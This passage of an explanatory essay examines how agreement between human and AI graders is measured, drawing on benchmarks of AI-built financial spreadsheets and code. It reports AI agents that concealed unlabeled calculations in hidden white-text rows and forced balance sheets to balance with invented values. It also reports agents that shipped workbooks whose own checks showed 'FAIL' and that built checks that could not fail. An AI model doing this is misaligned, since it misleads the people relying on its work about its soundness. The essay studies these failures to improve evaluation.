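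The intraclass correlation works with any number of graders. It divides the variance of the scores into a part due to the workbooks, $\sigma_w^2$, a part due to some graders being stricter than others, $\sigma_g^2$, and a remainder, $\sigma_e^2$. Shrout and Fleiss described several versions in 1979, and McGraw and Wong extended the system in 1996. The main choice is whether strictness counts as error:

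$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{absolute agreement} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

In the offset example, the estimated variances are 100 for workbooks, 50 for graders and zero for the remainder. Consistency is therefore 1, and absolute agreement is 100 / 150, or 0.67, the same as Lin's coefficient.

A paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the version omits essential information. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking automated judges against people, correctly labels r as a measure of correlation only. But its own analyses use a consistency version of the ICC, under which a judge that scored every answer ten points too low could still get a perfect result.

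Reporting the intraclass correlation for both consistency and absolute agreement makes an offset between graders visible. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 marked 31 English-language test essays. The correlation between ChatGPT's marks and the official examiners' was 0.77 for consistency but 0.61 for absolute agreement, and ChatGPT marked significantly lower than the examiners did.

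Researchers can also report the reliability of either a single grader or several graders' average. The average is usually more reliable because individual errors partly cancel. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) had three people rate each item and found intraclass correlations of 0.492 to 0.545 for a single person's ratings. By the standard formula, averaging three such ratings raises these to between 0.74 and 0.78. The higher figures apply to an audit that uses the averages, but not to a future audit with one grader per workbook.

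Here is how the main statistics come out for four of the invented examples, with differences calculated as the second grader's score minus the first's:

| Example | r | Mean difference | Mean absolute error | Limits of agreement | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader 10 points lower | 1 | −10 | 10 | −10 to −10 | 0.67 |
| One grader uses half the scale | 1 | 0 | 6 | −15.5 to 15.5 | 0.80 |
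| Eight scores near 70, two zeros | 0.99 | 0 | 2.4 | −7.8 to 7.8 | 0.99 |
| Eight scores near 98 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.0 to 3.0 | 0 |

Lin's coefficient falls when graders differ in strictness or in their use of the scale, but two zeros inflate it just as much as they inflate r. The intraclass correlation has the same weakness, since a wider spread of work increases $\sigma_w^2$. The limits of agreement don't depend on the spread in this way, but they don't show whether the differences between graders are small compared with the differences between workbooks. Limits of ±3 points would be excellent for most purposes but useless for ranking workbooks that all score 97 or 99.

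*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about German law, reports several statistics for this reason. It uses linear and rank correlations because it aims to rank AI systems. It also reports mean absolute error, because a judge whose scores differ from the human graders' by a constant amount can still have a high r. A separate statistic measures whether the judge and the human graders agree on who passes.

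### Claude Code marks an exam

AlGhamdi's study shows how much these statistics add to a correlation. AlGhamdi teaches a computer graphics course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mark handwritten midterm exams out of 20. AlGhamdi had already marked 20 of the exams without seeing the AI's marks.

Claude Code's totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the teacher's, but were 0.68 marks higher on average. The mean absolute error was 0.85 marks, and the limits of agreement were 0.66 marks below the teacher's total and 2.01 above. Lin's concordance coefficient, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.94, so the offset is small compared with the differences between students.

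The difference between the AI's and the teacher's marks can be large enough to change a student's grade. Students needed 10 marks to pass, 14 for a B and 17 for an A, and most scored between 10 and 15. A student who would get 9.5 from the teacher could easily pass with Claude Code. Of the 60 papers the AI marked, 46 received at least one flag, mainly because the grading rules flagged every paper within two marks of a boundary for human review. A university could not tell from the correlations of 0.97 and 0.94 that so many papers needed a second look.

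AlGhamdi also revised some marks before calculating these figures. The teacher's and the AI's marks differed by at least half a mark on 116 of 440 question parts. AlGhamdi re-examined these and changed 18 marks, 11 of the teacher's and seven of the AI's. He raised eight of the teacher's marks to match the AI's, and changed the seven AI marks to correct errors such as giving credit for a keyword without the idea behind it.

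Correcting clear mistakes makes sense if the aim is to give students the right marks, but the published statistics probably somewhat overstate how closely the AI matches a teacher who marks independently. AlGhamdi describes the revisions openly and left most of the disagreements in place, so the effect may be modest. Publishing the statistics for the original marks as well would have shown how large it was.

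### Kappa and how common each verdict is

Some graders give verdicts instead of scores, such as pass or fail. The obvious statistic is the share of cases in which they agree, but two graders who pass nearly everything will agree often even if they pay no attention to the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each grader gave the same mix of verdicts at random.

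Suppose two graders judge 100 workbooks and agree on 90. If both pass 45, both fail 45, and they split on the other ten, five each way, then $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If instead both pass 90 and they split on the other ten in the same way, each grader passes 95, $p_e$ rises to 0.905, and kappa is −0.05. The graders agree equally often in both cases, but kappa is low in the second because they never agree on a failure.

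*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example. For each of 45 research questions, three financial analysts compared a rubric written by experts with one generated by the researchers' AI system, without knowing which was which. They chose the rubric they would rather grade with, or declared a tie. The three pairs of analysts gave the same verdict on 36, 28 and 26 of the questions, about two-thirds on average. Yet Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.03.

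The analysts would often have agreed by chance because one verdict was so common. Of the 135 verdicts, 107 favoured the AI-generated rubric, 21 favoured the experts' and seven were ties. The analysts agreed 66.7% of the time, barely more than the 65.5% expected if they had assigned verdicts at random in these proportions.

Lee and colleagues also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.60. This coefficient uses a different formula to estimate chance agreement, and the estimate falls when one verdict dominates. Here the estimate is 17%.

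Whether 0.03 or 0.60 is the better figure to use depends on the claim. Each analyst separately preferred the AI-generated rubrics by a clear margin, so the low kappa doesn't undermine the finding that those rubrics were more popular overall. But the 0.60 would mislead a bank that wanted to know which questions still need an expert-written rubric, because the analysts agreed on that hardly more than chance would predict.

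Marks with several levels can produce the same puzzle. AlGhamdi used weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a large one. On two one-mark exam questions, the teacher and Claude Code gave identical marks 60% of the time, with average errors of 0.25 and 0.23 marks. Weighted kappa was 0.15 for the first question and 0.65 for the second. AlGhamdi attributes the low value to the AI rewarding definitions that didn't answer the question. That may be true, but kappa could also be lower because the marks on that question varied less or a few errors were large.

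### When only the order matters

Reporting only r can be reasonable when an audit ranks AI systems, because a constant offset in a grader's scores doesn't change the ranking, so the statistic need not penalise it. Ozturk Birim and colleagues make this argument for automated judges. They prefer correlations because many other coefficients assume that raters are interchangeable and use the scale in the same way, which is unrealistic for a machine and a panel of managers.

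For FrontierFinance, the defence largely holds for judging which of the two AI systems did better. If the 3.4-point scatter estimated above is right, regrading all 20 workbooks would probably change GPT-5.4's 9.1-point lead by at most about 3 points.

The judge's ranking is only reliable if its offset from the human scores is the same for everything being ranked, and r doesn't show whether it is. In the managerial study, the judge was about a point stricter than the managers overall, averaging 3.53 against their 4.58. But the gap was 0.5 points on actionability and 1.5 points on respect for constraints, which the managers rated highest of the four qualities and the judge rated lowest. Across all 40 pairs of ratings, r was 0.729.

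Ozturk Birim and colleagues mostly used the judge to compare ratings of the same quality under different conditions, such as before and after an expert clarified an ambiguous task. An offset that is constant for each quality cancels in such comparisons. It doesn't cancel if someone uses the judge's scores to decide which quality of the advice most needs improvement. Going by those scores, it would be respect for constraints, which the managers considered the advice's greatest strength.

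## How can graders agree on totals and disagree on the parts?

Ozturk Birim and colleagues reported each quality separately, so they could see that their judge was stricter about some qualities than others. A correlation between total scores doesn't show this. Two graders' totals can match closely even if their scores for one part of the rubric, such as the criteria on construction, are unrelated.

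### Variance, not points

Suppose a total score is the sum of several parts, each a criterion or a group of criteria. Suppose also that the expert's and the grader's scores for part $k$ have the same variance, $v_k$, and that scores for different parts are uncorrelated, whether they come from the same scorer or different ones. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between the expert's and the grader's scores for part $k$.

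The covariance of two sets of scores is the average product of their distances from their own averages. For part $k$ it equals $v_k\rho_k$. Since different parts are uncorrelated, the covariances of the parts add up to the covariance of the totals, and the variances add up in the same way. Dividing one sum by the other gives

$$r = \frac{\sum v_k\,\rho_k}{\sum v_k}$$

So the correlation of the totals is the average of the parts' correlations, with each part weighted by its variance.

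Now take a rubric with up to 100 points for accuracy and up to 100 for construction. Accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the two graders agree on them perfectly. Construction scores have a standard deviation of 3.8, and the two graders' scores are unrelated. Then

$$r = \frac{20^2 \times 1 + 3.8^2 \times 0}{20^2+3.8^2} = \frac{400}{414.4} \approx 0.965$$

Krumdick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 between their primary graders and lead expert. The graders may well have agreed about construction, but a correlation this high is possible even if they did not.

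Accuracy and construction are worth equal points in this example, but construction accounts for only 3.5% of the variance because most workbooks get similar construction scores. If we swap the two standard deviations, r drops to 0.035, even though the point values and the graders' agreement on each part stay the same.

If the graders disagree only about construction, construction's share of the variance multiplied by one minus the graders' correlation on it must equal 0.035. Their correlation on construction would be 0.5 if construction accounted for 7% of the variance, and 0.9 if it accounted for 35%. So a high r rules out serious disagreement about construction only if construction accounts for much of the difference between workbooks.

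In FrontierFinance's buyout rubric, the category for model engineering and reviewability carries about 9% of the points. If scores in that category had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the published totals, the category would account for about 2% of the variance in the totals. The graders could then disagree completely about that category and still reach a correlation of about 0.98 if they agreed on everything else. Other categories also reward good construction, so disagreement about it across all of them would lower the correlation more.

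### When the parts are correlated

Accuracy and construction are rarely independent, since a careful builder tends to do well at both. The formula then needs extra terms, because the expert's accuracy scores may be correlated with the grader's construction scores. For $K$ criteria with equal variances,

$$r = \frac{\rho+(K-1)\,c}{1+(K-1)\,a}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two graders' scores on the same criterion, $a$ is the correlation between one grader's scores on two different criteria, and $c$ is the correlation between one grader's scores on one criterion and the other grader's scores on a different criterion.

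Suppose there are ten criteria, with $\rho$ = 0.5 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0.4. The totals then correlate at 4.1 / 4.6, or 0.89, compared with 0.5 for each criterion. The correlation is higher for totals because overall quality raises or lowers all ten scores together, while the graders' random errors partly cancel.

That is good for ranking workbooks, but the same graders would be poor guides to what each workbook does well. To see whether a workbook is better in one respect than in another, we can subtract its score on one criterion from its score on the other. The correlation between the two graders' differences is

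$$\frac{\rho-c}{1-a} = \frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.17$$

So the graders largely agree about which workbooks are better and hardly agree about their relative strengths and weaknesses.

### Compensating differences

Graders can also give the same total for different reasons. Here are two invented workbooks:

| Workbook | Scored by | Figures (of 60) | Formulas (of 20) | Layout (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
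| A | Expert | 50 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| A | Grader | 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| B | Expert | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| B | Grader | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 |

In workbook A, the expert takes off ten points for a hard-coded forecast. The grader misses that but takes off ten for a confusing layout. In workbook B, they do the reverse. Their totals are identical, so the mean difference and the mean absolute error are both zero, and Lin's coefficient is 1. These statistics can expose an offset between graders, but they don't detect this disagreement. The builder of workbook A would still get contradictory advice from the two of them about what to fix.

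Some compensating differences are harmless. If a buyout model has interest expense typed in as a number instead of a formula, two graders might notice the same fault, but one deducts points under the debt schedule and the other under transparency. A reader can't tell this from a real disagreement by looking at the scores alone, but often can by reading the graders' written comments.

### The halo effect

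A grader who forms a good overall impression of a piece of work may score it generously on every criterion. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their subordinates. The officers' ratings of separate qualities, such as intelligence, physique and leadership, were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities could be.

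The halo effect can produce a very high correlation between graders if they share the same impression. Suppose that 70% of the variance in every criterion score comes from how polished a workbook looks, which both graders perceive in the same way, and the rest is random error. Then $\rho$, $a$ and $c$ are all 0.7, and with ten criteria the totals have a correlation of 7 / 7.3, or 0.96, even though neither grader has assessed anything but polish. If their impressions differ, the halo effect lowers the correlation, because a mistaken impression shifts all ten scores in the same direction and the errors don't cancel.

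In the example with the shared impression, the two graders' formula scores correlate no more closely with each other than one grader's formula scores do with the other's layout scores. Campbell and Fiske proposed this kind of comparison for psychological tests in 1959. Auditors need the scores for each criterion to make this comparison.

AI-built workbooks can look better than they are. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the work of junior investment bankers. Claude Opus 4.6 produced files that looked promising, but closer inspection showed that most of the key values in its financial models were hard-coded.

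### Essay marks and consulting reports

*NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) compares an AI model's marks with human marks for about 37,500 essays from a national writing test in New Zealand, which had four writing tasks. The human markers and the model scored each essay on accuracy, content, language and structure. The review gives statistics for both the part scores and the totals.

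Across the tasks, the correlations between the model's marks and the human marks ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 for single elements, with a mean of 0.826, and from 0.88 to 0.92 for the average of the four elements. In every task, the correlation was higher for the average than for any single element, as the formula for correlated parts predicts.

The review also shows that the offset between the model's scores and the human markers' scores varied by element. In one task, the model averaged 2.60 for content and the human markers averaged 2.88, but for accuracy the averages were 2.43 and 2.44. The correlations for the two elements were nearly identical (0.782 for content and 0.784 for accuracy). In the other three tasks, the model scored accuracy slightly higher than the human markers did and the other three elements lower, so the offsets partly cancelled in the total.

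The model distinguished less between the elements than the human markers did. Correlations between elements ranged from 0.45 to 0.60 in the human marks and from 0.54 to 0.83 in the model's marks. The model's marks for content, language and structure all correlated with one another above 0.8. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's marks reflect the same underlying structure of writing quality as the human marks.

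The higher correlations could also come from something like a halo effect, with the model giving similar marks for all three elements based on general quality. Or the human marks may contain more random error, which lowers the correlations between them. If each human mark had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 between two elements would show up as 0.56, which is the human average for these three elements. Correlations between the model's marks for one element and the human marks for another would help separate these explanations, but the review doesn't include them. The sample also affects the correlations because it contained only essays near the pass mark, and when essays have similar totals, a high mark on one element tends to go with a low mark on another.

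Asthana, Saksena and Sahu tested AI research agents in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026). Former management consultants scored 210 reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria. The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. The researchers conclude that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities instead of five.

The correlations between criteria varied, which suggests that the consultants weren't just recording a general impression of each report. The highest was between data integrity and the precision of calculations, which plausibly go together, and the lowest was between data integrity and format. A halo effect could still have raised all of them. Seven of the reports by OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored zero on every criterion, which also raises the correlations, as the two zeros did in the previous section's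 example.

Only one consultant scored each report, and a second person then reviewed the scores, so we can't calculate a correlation between independent graders. By the formula, if two graders shared only a general impression that gave every pair of criterion scores a correlation of 0.60, both within and between graders, their totals over five criteria would have a correlation of 3 / 3.4, or 0.88.

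### Totals that hide a decisive fault

Even when graders agree on every criterion, adding up the points can give a high score to unusable work. BankerToolBench tasks average 150 pass-or-fail criteria, weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). Lau and colleagues report that work scoring above 95 out of 100 can still be unfit to send to a client.

Graders can easily agree on totals while disagreeing on the parts, because a few criteria have little effect on the total. If 150 criteria have an average weight of 4, the weights sum to 600. An output that fails only two critical criteria, with a combined weight of 20, still scores 96.7 out of 100.

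A more striking case is a workbook from GAUGE, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, in which an AI agent modelled the telephone company Verizon. The workbook met 24 of the 25 applicable criteria (96%), failing only the requirement that the balance sheet balance. In all five forecast years, total assets differed from liabilities plus equity by more than 21% of total assets. A sheet of checks in the workbook displayed "FAIL" for each year, but the agent delivered it anyway. Simple addition would give this workbook 60 out of 100, which sounds mediocre but usable.

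Poeltl and colleagues note that an agent that returned the MBABench-2.0 input file unchanged would generally score around 50%. Many of the 129 criteria concern structure and format, which the input file already partly satisfies, and accuracy carries only 19% of the weight. A score of 75% may therefore mean that an agent earned only half of the remaining points, which a correlation between graders wouldn't show.

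### How gates work

Gates can stop a high total from hiding such faults, and benchmarks apply them in different ways:

| Source | What triggers the gate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | Wrong filings or fiscal periods | The workbook gets zero |
| Lu and colleagues | Any of eight structural faults | A cap on the score, from 35 to 60 depending on the fault |
| Asthana and colleagues | Zero on any of the five criteria | The stricter version of the score becomes zero |
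| Poeltl and colleagues | A wrong final answer, or too many broken criteria at any level of importance | The workbook doesn't pass, but keeps its score |

In GAUGE, a workbook's final score is its average or the lowest cap it triggers, whichever is smaller. An unbalanced balance sheet caps the score at 40, typed numbers in more than 10% of forecast cells cap it at 50, and a forecast that depends on information from after the task's cut-off date caps it at 35. The Verizon workbook averaged 69.6 on GAUGE's own scale, which gives more credit for a basic pass than simple addition does. The cap lowered its score by almost 30 points.

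The pass rule in MBABench-2.0 also covers how a model is built. One task asks for a model of a company in daily steps over ten years, with 130 questions about the results. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all of them correctly. It still didn't pass, because the company model's timeline was fixed to the dates in the task and the model broke when key inputs changed substantially. Those are two violations at the highest level of importance, and the rule allows only one.

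Gates can make disagreement between graders more visible. When people decide whether a gate applies, one grader might apply GAUGE's cap to the Verizon workbook while another doesn't, which would put their totals almost 30 points apart. A disagreement that would otherwise affect only one criterion's score would then lower r noticeably. But if the graders agree about the gate, the low scores it produces raise r and can hide disagreement about everything else.

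### Totals, gates and profiles

The main argument for a total score is that it contains less noise than its parts, as the New Zealand marks illustrate. A single number also makes AI systems easy to rank, and gates may barely change the ranking. When Lu and colleagues replaced their gated scores with simple addition, the order changed for only 11 of the 276 pairs of AI agents. In ten of those 11, though, simple addition favoured the agent that triggered gates more often. Gates therefore matter less for a general ranking than for deciding whether a particular workbook is usable.

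Gates can also penalise sound work. In an early version of GAUGE, 77% of the AI-built workbooks triggered the citation gate, because the gate required every number in the accompanying memo to appear in a separate file of assumptions. Lu and colleagues narrowed it to citations that point to a missing or empty cell. They also meant a set of models by professional brokers never to trigger a gate, but several gates penalised these models for broken links to data services or an unusual layout. In the main study, senior analysts triggered gates on 17% of their completed workbooks, compared with 10% for the best AI agent, although the analysts' average score was 35 points higher. Lu and colleagues explain that an AI agent can follow a required layout more exactly than a person does.

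Requiring work to meet every critical criterion may be too strict a test to separate good work from bad. In BankerToolBench, the best agent, GPT-5.4, met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks, and most of the others did so on 1%. Lau and colleagues therefore also set a pass mark on the total score, chosen to match bankers' judgements that work needed only light edits or none. GPT-5.4 reached it on 16% of tasks, so most of that work must have failed at least one critical criterion. Either some of those criteria weren't critical, or work that fails one can be closer to usable than the failure suggests.

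A gate is easiest to defend when the fault makes the work unusable and a simple rule can detect it, as with a balance sheet that is off by a fifth. It is harder to defend for a judgement such as whether a workbook is easy to audit, because one grader's opinion could remove most of the score.

The alternative is a profile, a separate score for each part of the rubric, and it can reveal differences that a total hides. GPT-5.4 had the highest total in BankerToolBench and led on transparency and internal consistency, but Opus 4.6 led on client readiness and presentation. In the consulting study, Opus 4.6 scored zero for data integrity on 22 of its 70 reports, but scored zero for relevance on only five. Its average score was 50.2 without the gate and 38.5 with it. The average for o3 barely changed because its zeros were all in seven reports that had failed completely anyway.

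But each score in a profile is less reliable than the total, and differences between the scores can be less reliable still. In the example with ten criteria, the totals correlated at 0.89, but the differences between criteria correlated at only 0.17. Averaging over many workbooks reduces random error, so a profile of an AI system is usually more trustworthy than a profile of one workbook. Averaging doesn't remove an offset that affects only one part, such as the New Zealand model's strict scoring of content.

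The main finding of the FrontierFinance audit is that the AI systems were good at extracting information and bad at building workbooks. If the primary graders were stricter than the expert about construction but not about data, this contrast would look larger than it is. If they were more lenient about construction only, it would look smaller. The correlation of 0.965 can't distinguish these cases, but the average difference between the expert's and the graders' scores in each category would.

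## Why do graders disagree about how a piece of work is built?

In the FrontierFinance audit, the primary graders and the lead expert disagreed mostly about construction quality, which is how soundly a piece of work is built, apart from whether its results are right. Two aspects matter especially in spreadsheets: verifiability, which is how easily another person can trace and check a result, and maintainability, which is how easily another person can change or extend the work without breaking it.

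### One calculation, built three ways

A spreadsheet cell contains either a typed value or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. The screen normally shows only the value, so a reader has to click on the cell to find out which it is.

Suppose a company expects to earn $4 million next year before interest and tax. It owes $10 million at 6% interest and pays 25% tax on its profit. Cells B1 to B4 contain these four inputs, in that order. Interest is $0.6 million, which leaves $3.4 million before tax. Tax takes another $0.85 million, so the profit after tax is $2.55 million. Here are three ways to put that answer in a spreadsheet:

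| Version | What the builder enters | Answer at 6% interest | Answer at 8% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted number | `2.55` | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| One long formula | `=(B1-B2*B3)*(1-B4)` | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| Separate labelled steps | Interest (B5): `=B2*B3`<br>Profit before tax (B6): `=B1-B5`<br>Tax (B7): `=B6*B4`<br>Profit after tax (B8): `=B6-B7` | 2.55 | 2.40 |

At a 6% interest rate, the three answers are identical. If the rate rises to 8%, the right answer is 2.40, but the pasted number stays at 2.55 and the screen shows no warning.

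Separate steps make mistakes easier to find, though they don't prevent them. Suppose earnings fall to $0.5 million, less than the interest. The company loses $0.1 million and would normally owe no tax. Both versions with formulas apply the 25% tax rate to the loss anyway and give a loss of $0.075 million. The long formula shows only that result, which looks plausible. In the version with separate steps, the tax line shows −0.025, and a reader who sees a negative tax bill will probably ask why.

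The long formula is also harder to extend. If the company takes out a second loan at a different rate, someone has to rewrite the formula, whereas in the stepped version they can add a line for the new interest and subtract it from profit. Rewriting is easy with four inputs, but formulas in real financial models can be much longer.

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheet tasks, gives an example of a correct workbook that goes wrong when someone extends it. A formula adds up the sales of three people. When someone enters a fourth person, Diana, in the row below, the total leaves out her $6,700 because the formula covers only the original three rows.

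Such faults matter in finance because the person who builds a model is seldom the only one to use it. Yen and colleagues explain that analysts give their models to managers, who contest the assumptions and try their own before making a decision. A manager who changes a growth rate in a workbook full of pasted numbers may wrongly conclude that growth makes no difference, because pasted numbers don't update.

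### Right answers in badly built workbooks

Yen and colleagues tested more than 18 AI agents, mostly on tasks from financial modelling competitions. One task was a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows. The web version of Claude filled the output columns with correct numbers that it had calculated outside the spreadsheet, so the spreadsheet contained no calculation showing why the simulation made a loss in a particular row.

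In another task, the agent had to add up a company's earnings over the last four quarters. Its formula was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the answer came out right. For example, if a company earned 5.0, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 and 5.0 million in five consecutive quarters, the last four add up to 20.0, and so do the first four. If the company later corrects the latest quarter to 6.0, the right total becomes 21.0, but a formula that covers the first four quarters still gives 20.0.

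The benchmark's automated judge caught both faults, which a comparison with an answer key would miss, because it also examined how the agent had produced the values.

Krumdick and colleagues describe more elaborate examples from FrontierFinance. Financial models often include a grid that shows how a result changes with two inputs, such as an investor's return at different purchase and sale prices. Excel has a built-in tool for this, called a data table, but one AI agent instead built roughly 88 rows of supporting calculations, left them unlabeled, made the text white and hid the rows. A grader who looked only at the grid would have had no reason to suspect this, and the next person to change the model could easily break calculations they didn't know existed.

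The agents also often forced balance sheets to balance by inserting implausible, invented values. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity, so a gap between the two sides reveals a mistake somewhere in the workbook. Closing the gap without fixing the mistake is arguably worse than leaving the sheet unbalanced, because it removes the sign that would have alerted a reader. Two graders could easily score such a workbook differently if one accepted the balanced totals and the other checked where the balancing figure came from.

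### What newer agents build

Newer models have since overtaken the two that FrontierFinance tested. In MBABench-2.0, from October 2026, the best agent passed only 16% of the 101 tasks. The longest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours.

On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the most accurate agent got everything right only 59% of the time. Accuracy and construction quality didn't always go together. Poeltl and colleagues ran the same AI models in several commercial products, such as a chat app, a coding tool and an Excel add-in. A model's accuracy was similar across the products, but its pass rate, which also depends on construction, varied a lot.

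The agent that answered all 130 questions about a ten-year daily model failed partly because its timeline was fixed. This fault was common on that task, where 11 of the 14 agents that ran in commercial or public tools made their timelines too rigid. To postpone the start by a year, a company would have to edit such a model by hand. In a well-built model, all other dates depend on a single labelled start date, so the user changes only one cell.

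Some workbooks contained checks that could hardly fail. In one, an agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In dozens of workbooks, an overall indicator could show "OK" even when some of the checks it summarized had broken. One such indicator counted only cells that displayed "FAIL", so it missed checks that produced an error message. A grader in a hurry might give such a workbook credit for having checks, while a more thorough one might deduct points because they don't work.

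### Why graders reach different verdicts

Two graders checking a revenue figure against a company's filings can both see the right answer. Faults in how a spreadsheet is built are harder to find because they don't show in the displayed values. A grader has to click through cells, follow formulas between sheets, or change an input and see what happens. Two equally competent graders who check different cells can therefore find different faults.

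Thorough checking also takes time. The FrontierFinance rubrics have up to 140 criteria. At a little over two and a half hours per task, a grader using the longest rubric would have about a minute for each criterion. Krumdick and colleagues told the graders to consider the full structure and outputs of each model, but they don't describe any standard tests, such as changing the interest rate in every workbook. One grader may have tried this while another only read the formulas.

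Graders can also see the same thing and disagree about whether it is a fault. Public guidelines for financial modelling leave some conventions open, such as whether costs appear as negative numbers, and firms set their own rules for these. A grader from a firm that writes costs as negatives may find the opposite convention confusing. Two layouts can also be equally good. Yen and colleagues show one worksheet that subtracts total costs from revenue and another that multiplies the profit on each unit by the number sold. They consider both valid, but a grader who is used to one might take points off the other.

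How serious a fault is depends partly on who will use the file next. A fixed ten-year horizon may not matter to a team that needs the model for one decision this week, but it could cause problems for years if the firm plans to reuse the model for other deals. Graders' skills can also affect their judgement. The FrontierFinance rubrics deduct more points for mistakes that take longer to fix, so a grader who could replace the pasted values in ten minutes may consider them a smaller problem than one who would need an afternoon.

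The graders' professional background may have contributed to the disagreement in FrontierFinance, where the annotators had mainly built templates, not complete financial models. This is an inference, since FrontierFinance reports no results that would test it. People who build templates expect others to reuse them, so they may be strict about fixed dates and missing labels. Those who build models for particular deals may care more about whether the debt calculations still work when earnings fall than about reuse, and might be quicker to recognise that 88 rows of calculations are a substitute for one built-in tool. If so, which group is stricter could depend on the fault.

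### How far software professionals agree

Researchers have measured a similar problem more directly in software, where a program can produce the right output and still be difficult to read or change. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020), in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, had 70 professionals rate code from nine Java projects. The raters saw one file at a time and responded to five statements on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The statements covered whether the code was easy to read, clear in meaning, complex, in need of splitting up, and maintainable overall. The final dataset covers 519 files with at least three valid ratings each.

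Schnappinger and colleagues compared 2,872 pairs of ratings, each from two people who had rated the same file. In 73.4% of the pairs, the two raters differed by at least one point on at least one of the five statements. In 17.2%, the differences added up to more than five points, or over one point per statement on average. In one case they added up to 13 out of a possible 15. One rater thought the file was easy to read and maintain, and the other thought the opposite. The researchers could see arguments for both views, because the file had both simple and complex parts, and its variable names were unclear but its documentation was good.

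Several features of the study may have increased disagreement. The raters received no training and followed their own idea of each quality rather than a rubric that describes what earns each score. They couldn't see how a file connected to the rest of the program. The researchers also deliberately included more unusual files than a random sample would contain. So the 17.2% doesn't estimate how often trained graders with a rubric would disagree.

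A shared working environment may help graders agree. Among raters from one company, only 9.9% of pairs differed by more than five points. Common conventions could explain this, but so could familiarity with the same kind of software. Other groups of raters showed no such difference.

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) reports that individual raters in this dataset matched the consensus with an average F1 score of 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rater misses problems or reports ones that aren't there. But the consensus was a weighted vote that included each rater's own rating, so 0.88 probably overstates how well a rater would match a consensus of other people.

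Agreement also depends on the aspect of the code. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found mostly moderate to good agreement, by guidelines commonly used for the intraclass correlation:

| Aspect of the code | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Logical separation of functions | 0.81 |
| Clear goal | 0.79 |
| Formatting and style | 0.70 |
| Named constants instead of unexplained numbers | 0.69 |
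| Clear names | 0.67 |
| Familiar patterns | 0.53 |

Agreement was lowest about familiarity, which makes sense because familiarity depends on what a developer has seen before. Agreement about unexplained numbers in code, which are much like hard-coded values in a spreadsheet, was only 0.69, even though a reader can see whether a number has a name. Developers may differ about when such a number matters.

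### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Deciding whether to accept a change to a software project is similar to deciding whether a workbook is ready for a client. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the main code. Researchers can compare this decision with the results of automated tests.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made such a comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks in its *Research Update* (2025). Of the attempts, 38% passed the automated tests, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff also reviewed the code for five kinds of fault that would prevent a merge: missing or incorrect core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting problems, and other weaknesses such as code that was hard to maintain. METR concluded that automated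 tests alone overestimate what the AI can do.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes were attempts to fix real problems in those projects, and all those in the main analysis had passed automated tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI, although they may sometimes have guessed.

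The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the AI results to this baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. The models' acceptance rates were about 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment, and still about 24 points below after it.

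Construction quality explains only part of the gap. Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests missed it. Others worked but were too wordy or didn't follow the project's standards.

The 68% is more relevant to disagreement between graders, because it means that nearly a third of the changes one reviewer had accepted didn't satisfy another. Yet when the maintainers rated how close each human-written change came to being acceptable, the average, including both accepted and rejected changes, was about 90%. Around 85% of the changes were rated 80% or higher, so some of the rejected ones must have come close. METR attributes this partly to subjective judgement about the last improvements a change needs. Graders could likewise give a workbook similar scores and still disagree about whether to send it to a client.

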